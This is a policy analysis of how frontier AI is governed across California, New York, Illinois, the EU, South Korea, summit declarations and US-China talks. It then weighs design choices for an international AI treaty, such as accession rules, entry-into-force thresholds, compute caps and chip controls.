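The three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In practice, they are easier to enforce against the leading American developers, which have offices, customers and bank accounts within reach of a state court. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to download may have none of these, and its revenue may be too low for the full set of duties to apply.

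### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

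The act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce any risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can request access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

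The act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil society groups and published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk commit to writing a risk framework, similar to the one California requires, and to reporting incidents by set deadlines. The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

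Any provider can sign the code without another signatory's consent. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, included 26 companies that accepted the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

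Meta refused to sign the code, but the EU AI Act still binds it as long as it offers its models in Europe. The code is only one way to meet the act's obligations, so refusing to sign it differs from staying out of a treaty, which frees a state from the treaty's obligations. The EU can impose these rules because few developers want to give up its market. If a country with a small market passed the same law, companies might withhold their models.

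South Korea has taken a similar approach with much lower penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

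The European and American rules differ on models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the code asks its signatories to assess risks before that point. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The difference matters more as companies use their strongest models for research before anyone outside has access to them.

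### Summit declarations and company pledges

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, each of which produced a text that states could endorse.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the governments present |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministerial statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
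| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | None of the leading AI powers |

The Bletchley declaration, signed by both the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Seoul ministers went further by discussing thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without mitigation. The hosts of the Paris summit turned to access, jobs and sustainability. Britain said the Paris text had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice, while US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The New Delhi summit concentrated on development and on spreading AI's benefits.

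The number of endorsements tripled while the commitments on severe risks became weaker. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth that treaty scholars describe, though each host also chose the theme it cared about. Signing at New Delhi did not mean that the United States had changed its mind, as the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

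Companies promised more than governments did. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

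Nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments, but they probably made the later laws easier to pass. Several developers had written frameworks before Seoul, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. When California required a published framework two years later, most of the companies affected already had one, so the law mainly stopped them from dropping it.

California's law also gave these frameworks some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the developer still writes the framework, decides which risks are too high, and can change the text as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

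### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing advanced models after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco with ten members. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement covers research, testing, common guidance and help for countries with less expertise, but it has no accession clause. In practice, a new member would need the existing members to accept it, and at the end of 2025 the network still had only its ten founders.

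China is the most important country outside the network. It presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. India has also announced an institute and signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which supported cooperation between such institutes.

The network's main work has been joint testing. Members ran the same tests on the same models and compared results, first in a pilot on a Meta model, then in ten languages, and in 2025 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises showed how much small differences in method can change a result, which matters if governments are to rely on each other's tests. Members have also agreed on general principles for assessing risk. None of this obliges a company to submit a model or a government to act on a finding.

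In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. British officials could examine the unreleased American models only because the companies let them.

Priorities have also changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The technical work continued, so the network may have changed its name to keep the United States in.

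### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers the agreement in three sentences. The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither text defines an incident or specifies who must report one, or how soon.

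Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

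Trump and Xi held their next talks in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this. It quotes Xi as proposing that the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Both governments did publish an earlier understanding, from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

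On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), drawing on White House pool reports, quotes him as then saying that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) is closer to that reading. Either version amounts to refusing a treaty, but a president who opposes only globalist rules could still accept strict American ones.

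Rivalry also limits what the dialogue can cover. Three days before the talks, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Export controls limit a competitor's AI development, but the United States accepts no matching limit itself.

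### Disclosure has spread, but limits and inspection have not

The EU and the three states, four of the five jurisdictions with frontier laws, now require large developers to write down how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. These rules were easy to copy because they cost the leading companies little and work even if other governments do nothing. California, for example, learns about an incident at a developer whether or not New York has a similar law. Legislators could also copy another state's text, as many parliaments did with the offences in the Budapest Convention.

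Limits on development are different because a jurisdiction that adopts them alone holds back its own developers while those elsewhere continue. That may be why New York dropped the ban on unsafe deployment and why no law caps the size or capability of a model. The EU's power to order a model off its market comes closest to a binding limit, but a company could comply by withdrawing the model from Europe and continuing to develop it at home.

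No government can send inspectors to a developer in another country without permission. The European Commission can demand access to a foreign company's model and fine it for refusing, which gives the Commission some of an inspector's power over companies that want European customers. Illinois auditors will examine large developers wherever they are based, but the developers choose and pay them. Neither approach would cover a state-backed project that sells nothing abroad.

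Copying has also left each authority with its own information. Under SB 53, California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that does not name companies. If an American model helps someone attack a hospital in Kenya, the developer may have to tell California officials within 15 days, but California's law does not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, but the network does not require its members to share such reports.

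## Joining rules for an agreement on frontier AI

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements that would go beyond the disclosure rules now in national laws by capping the training of powerful models or letting foreign inspectors check it. They have written in detail about what the parties would have to do, but much less about how a state would join or how many states would have to ratify before an agreement took effect, even though a demanding ratification requirement has kept the nuclear test ban treaty out of force for thirty years.

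### Membership in the existing proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from the previous two years and proposed their own conditional AI safety treaty. Under this treaty, a developer could train a model with more than a set amount of computing power only if it passed audits. Public AI safety institutes would test the model, and accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the parties would have to make the developer pause.

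Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. Their provisions cover computing thresholds, audits, cloud companies and inspections, but include no accession clause and no threshold for entry into force, so a treaty on these lines could start without either country. AI safety institutes would set and revise the amount of computing power that triggers the rules. A country without an institute would therefore be joining a treaty whose most important number other governments decide. China is outside the institutes' international network.

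*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

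The wider coalition would expand to as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of Washington and Beijing to bring in nearly all of them. Security and access to computing would be further inducements, with sanctions as a last resort. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up. The main text does not explain how the council would choose a third member, or whether either founder could veto one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the draft an example, so negotiators could choose different terms.

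The lower the computing threshold at which the rules begin, the more states have to join. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models and would start regulating at 10²¹ operations. Other drafts start at 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, and California's law at 10²⁶. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, which were state of the art in 2023, could pass 10²¹ in about a day and a half if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. Many universities could do that, so a treaty with this threshold would need almost every country to join. A threshold of 10²⁶ would affect a handful of companies in very few countries.

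In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. A government would earn its certificate by enforcing the organisation's standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips from them. A newcomer would then be judged on whether it meets the standards and not, at least on paper, on whether existing members like it.

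Most of these drafts rely on chips for verification, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that sellers could report transfers, cloud companies could check their customers, and an international registry could track an identifier built into each chip. Scher and colleagues would also have police and intelligence agencies find the chips that already exist. They would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

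An agreement verified through chips would need the participation of some places that have no frontier developer. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. The Netherlands could accede to any open treaty. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to any clause that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting separate customs territories as well as states, which is how Taiwan joined in 2002. An agreement on chips would probably need a similar clause or a side arrangement to include Taiwan.

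### The Manchester Compact

Britain has begun with a forum and four principles, and has left the legal form open. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails:

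- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks; and
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The timetable is short. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency later in December, and Burnham will host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, the timeline could change dramatically.

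The Prime Minister's Office did not specify whether the compact would be binding or which states could join it. The G20 works by consensus and has no accession procedure. Its leaders usually issue declarations, which need no ratification, so Burnham could get one in a year, but nobody could enforce it. The guardrails on incidents and independent checks are close to duties that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already impose. A G20 text would add to these laws mainly if it brought in China, India and other members without them, or if governments agreed to share what they learn.

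Burnham argues that Britain is well placed to broker an agreement because it has good relations on all sides. At the United Nations in September he offered to be an "honest broker" and mentioned Britain's links with the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he hoped to broker a global agreement. A day later, Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, noted that President Trump rejects global rules of this kind. Norway and Finland had just launched their own initiative for international control of AI, backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

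These two efforts point to different memberships. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the presidency to secure global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, which increasingly see the need for it. Britain could do both if the middle powers prepared a text that the United States and China later accepted, but it would have to choose if those two would accept only a weaker text than the middle powers wanted.

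Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's report on the British plan, uses the heading "coalition of the willing". Britain would first need to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. If consensus fails, a group of willing states could still adopt the standards, but a group without the United States and China would leave out most frontier development.

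Enikos's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and rallied rich countries behind stricter financial regulation. Britain has somewhat less influence over AI than it had over finance. London was one of the world's two main financial centres, so banks had to care about British rules. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most leading AI developers are American or Chinese and would lose less by ignoring Britain than banks would have.

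### A few founders or every state

Negotiators who want a binding agreement would first have to decide whom to invite. The best argument for starting with the states that host leading developers is that only they can keep its main promise. Scher and colleagues add that an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to approve each change, which matters when the technology changes quickly. But even two states can take years to agree. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991.

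Opinions differ on whether the United States and China are moving closer. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the major powers are starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks. Its evidence includes Chinese and Emirati frameworks for frontier risks and an American plan for a protocol with Beijing to keep advanced models from terrorists. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) bases its conclusion on where governments met. The G7 invited AI executives to its summit in France, the United Nations convened all 193 members in Geneva, and China prepared its own conferences. Both could be right, since two governments can fear the same danger and still disagree about who should write the rules.

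The best argument for inviting every state is that a small agreement may not last. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would perhaps take a couple of years to catch up. The founders would have about two years to bring in every other state that mattered. Papua New Guinea took almost that long to join the Budapest Convention after the parties agreed to invite it.

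Talks open to all states also give later members less reason to complain that others wrote the rules, as India did about cybercrime. But they take years, as they did for the UN cybercrime convention. Governments could divide the work by subject. The states with leading developers could negotiate the limits on training, while all states negotiated the duties to report incidents and help victims. Those duties are what countries like Kenya need most, and they place little burden on the states with leading developers.

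According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas propose a framework convention that would set general duties, with separate protocols that would add specific ones. A cautious state could join the convention first and the protocols later. Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols and their deadlines at the start, because a framework can otherwise stay vague for years.

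### Free accession or consent

If an agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, each additional party under inspection makes the others safer, even when it is the state they distrust most. Keeping that state out leaves it free to do what the agreement forbids. Parties with a veto over new members might also use it in unrelated disputes. The United States might block Iran, and China might block anything that looked like recognition of Taiwan. These are strong reasons for free accession, which can also be useful in an emergency, as when Syria joined the chemical weapons ban within weeks.

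The case for consent depends on what members receive. Incident reports may describe exactly how a safeguard failed, and test methods may show how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. If membership also gave access to advanced chips, a government could join, buy them and leave, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with reactors and expertise. Existing parties would have good reason to vet anyone seeking this information or hardware.

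Starting duties before benefits would greatly reduce the conflict. Any state could join but would have to accept inspection immediately. It would receive chips and sensitive reports only after inspectors had certified that its rules worked, and would lose these benefits if it stopped enforcing the rules. Trager's certificates would suit this arrangement. Somebody would still have to decide who passes, and members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) often used such discretion to reward friendly states. An expert body could make these decisions, and overturning one could require a large majority of the parties.

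### When the agreement takes effect

An entry threshold for a frontier AI agreement could count states, name them, or measure how much of the relevant computing power they control. A worked example with invented figures shows the differences. Suppose five states hold all the computing power suitable for training frontier models:

- A has 55 per cent;
- B has 20 per cent;
- C has 10 per cent;
- D has 8 per cent; and
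- E has 7 per cent.

Under a share threshold T, the agreement enters into force once the states that have ratified it hold at least T of the total. If a state with share s refuses to ratify, the others hold 1 − s, so that state can block the agreement alone if 1 − s is less than T.

The last column of the table assumes that each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, and that many states without such computing power also ratify.

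| Rule | Who can block alone | Smallest share covered at the start | Chance of taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 45% | Nobody | 45% | 88% |
| T = 60% | A | 62% | 80% |
| T = 85% | A and B | 85% | 59% |
| Any five ratifications | Nobody | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| A and B named | A and B | 75% | 64% |
| All five named | Each of the five | 100% | 33% |

At a threshold of 45 per cent, A could bring the agreement into force by itself, which would be absurd, so a share rule also needs a minimum number of states. If A refused, all four of the others would have to ratify, and their combined share would exactly equal the threshold. At 60 per cent, A and any one of the others are enough. At 85 per cent, A and B need either C or both D and E, so C cannot block alone but can block together with D or E.

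The Council of Europe's AI convention used a five-ratification rule. An agreement on frontier AI with the same rule would almost certainly take effect, but it could do so without A or B. C, D and E could bring it into force with two states that have no computing power, and it would then cover 25 per cent of computing power. This may be acceptable for an agreement on reporting incidents, but it would be a poor basis for a cap on training.

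The formula covers only one refusal at a time. Of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold, the United States had about 36 per cent and Russia about 17. The United States could not block the protocol alone, because the other states had 64 per cent. Once it refused, the remaining states had only 47 per cent without Russia, so Russia gained a veto. The protocol took effect in February 2005, three months after Russia ratified. In the example, if A refused under the 45 per cent rule, each of the other four would have a veto.

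The best argument for a share threshold is that it secures coverage without making the agreement depend on every listed government. It also avoids singling out states, a practice India resented in the test ban. But shares of computing power can change quickly. If B doubled its computing power and the others' stayed the same, A and E together would fall from 62 per cent of the total to 52 per cent, and their ratifications would no longer meet a 60 per cent threshold. Kyoto avoided this problem by using shares from a fixed year. An AI agreement could do the same, though the figures would soon be out of date.

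Measurement is a larger problem. Negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts toward the share of the United States or of the host country. They would also need reliable figures for chips that governments and companies keep secret, even though finding those chips is one purpose of the agreement. A dispute over the shares could hold up the agreement just as a refusal to ratify could.

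Naming the United States and China avoids these disputes and assures each that the limits could not bind it alone. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact does not need trust between the two if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Neither government is likely to accept such brakes unless it knows the other has too. Naming them also gives each a veto, which is tolerable with two named states but would be reckless with 44.

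For an agreement that caps training, requiring two named states and a modest minimum number of others to join before it takes effect looks like the better choice. The drafters should add a fallback date, as the Council of Europe did for its revised data protection treaty, after which willing parties could apply the less demanding provisions among themselves. Without that date, a refusal by either named state could also delay the reporting duties, which work without them.

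### States that already have frontier models

States that already host frontier developers would give up the most under a cap, and their intelligence services would probably do much of the checking. They are unlikely to accept rules that a majority of other states could change. This is the strongest argument for giving them special status. MIRI's Executive Council would do this by giving the United States and China control over the agreement, though the same cap would apply to everyone.

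The case for equal treatment is also strong. India has always rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes and hopes to become a major AI power, so it would probably resist a council run by two rivals. Equal rules would give such states less reason to stay out and would avoid arguments about which countries deserve a seat.

A training cap that applies equally to all states can still divide them into two classes. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI but stop new training above 10²⁴ operations. They note that some existing models exceed this cap, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times as many operations to train. States whose companies had trained such models before the cap took effect would keep them, and nobody else could lawfully build an equivalent. The start date would thus work much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January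 1967.

An announced cutoff would also encourage a rush, since every developer would want to finish its largest training run before that date. A date in the past, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, would prevent this, but it is harder to apply to AI because a company may keep a finished model to itself for months, whereas other countries can detect a nuclear test. Governments could instead apply the cap provisionally from the day they sign, and the first inspections could establish which models already exist.

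Another way to narrow the gap is to share what the leaders have. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a benefit of membership. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow models above 10²³ operations only in a joint international laboratory, up to a higher limit that nobody could exceed. Member states would then share in the most advanced work, whatever they had built before. But the laboratory would need a host country and a rule on who gets its results. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt any international laboratory.

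If the United States and China will join only with special status, the treaty should at least make that status expire unless the parties renew it. The other states would then keep the kind of leverage that states without nuclear weapons lost in 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely.

### Chips or market access

To make staying out costly, the parties can restrict the supply of chips, restrict access to their markets, or do both.

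Chip controls directly restrict the activity that the agreement is trying to limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, and acting against smuggling. A non-party without its own chip factories would then find it very difficult to train a frontier model, even if its government wanted to. By contrast, the trade limits in the chemical weapons ban cost outsiders some business but do not stop them from making weapons.

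The threat of losing American chips is a weaker incentive for China, which makes its own chips and has already lost most of its access to American ones through export controls. Washington would instead have to promise to lift the controls once China had joined and accepted inspection. It looks unlikely to make that promise credible while it relies on keeping its lead over China.

Market access can affect states that make their own chips, because their companies still want foreign customers. Under Trager's scheme, a state must restrict AI trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate, so the pressure to join grows as more states are certified. A developer could ignore the certified states if they bought a tenth of its output, but if they bought three-quarters, it would quickly lobby its government to join. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues,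 which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

Market limits are weak because AI is easy to hide inside other products. A customs officer can identify a shipment of chips but not a car part whose designer used an uncertified model. If a developer gives its model away, foreign governments have no sales to block. Trade limits could also harm countries that pose no risk but lack the officials needed to get a certificate, so these countries would need help first.

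Withholding chips therefore works better against a state that would have to import its computing power, while withholding market access works better against one that already has chips and sells AI abroad. Neither has much effect on a government that builds a model in secret for its own use.

### How far the treaty precedents apply

Most of the precedents for these choices come from weapons treaties. Frontier AI differs from weapons in ways that could undermine the comparison.

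**Models can be copied.** A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, cannot recall them, whereas Syria could ship its declared chemicals abroad for destruction and South Africa could dismantle its bombs. People in every country may have copies within hours, and a state outside the agreement could use the model without building its own. By publishing a dangerous model, one company in a non-party state could undo what the parties had achieved.

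One reply is that the agreement would mainly limit the next model. Even with a published model, a developer still needs a large stock of chips to train a much more capable one. Security rules could also protect unpublished models. But this reply works only while the risks from existing models are tolerable. Scher and colleagues accept that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require more intrusive measures. An agreement therefore has to include the likely publishers before they release such a model, because joining afterwards would not undo the release.

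Copying also makes withdrawal more dangerous. A party that leaves on three or six months' notice keeps its models and whatever it has learned from inspections and shared tests. The drafters could require a departing state to return imported chips or keep them under inspection. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have discussed similar conditions for nuclear equipment since North Korea left.

AI capabilities change faster than treaties, so a state that seemed too small to matter when accession talks began could matter by the time it joined. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall to a ninth during a two-year accession. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that their draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities, would need about two years to perform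 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. After two years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days.

Governments can shorten some of this delay. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they would have few laws to change and could accede quickly, as many did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties could also adjust technical limits without a new ratification. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators may need to revise such thresholds every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces the gains, although they know this is controversial.

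Flexible limits have a drawback for newcomers, whose parliaments would be approving a rule that could become much stricter a year later. Many newcomers would want a right to object to changes or an easy way to leave, and either would weaken the agreement. The founders might reasonably accept a right to object for small states and refuse it to any state with a large stock of chips.

Governments can also move fast when they are frightened. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination and how to prepare for one. Joining rules are part of that preparation. If a text with an open accession clause already existed, governments could join it in the weeks after an incident instead of arguing about whom to invite. But a crisis might equally lead them to blame each other, particularly if nobody could establish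 which country's model was responsible.

**Private companies train most frontier models, and companies cannot accede to a treaty.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, was meant to contain bombs that governments built. The companies also know more about the models than their governments do. Before announcing his plans, Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research.

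Treaties have dealt with private industry before. Most of the sites that chemical weapons inspectors can visit in peacetime belong to companies, and each party must make its own companies comply. Frontier developers should be easier to find than chemical plants, because there are few of them and they depend on large data centres that they cannot move quickly. A developer might still build its next data centre in a state outside the agreement. Certifying jurisdictions would partly address this, because the company would lose customers in the certified states, and chip controls could keep chips from reaching the new site.

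A government that joins may still not restrain companies that it regards as national assets. An American administration could ratify an agreement and then interpret it leniently for its own developers, and other parties would suspect China of doing the same. Giving inspectors the right to enter company sites would help, as would protecting employees who report violations. Companies could also sign a parallel code that holds them to the same limits, as many did with the EU's Code of Practice. Governments would still need to join, since nobody could compel the companies that missed their Seoul deadline to publish a safety framework.
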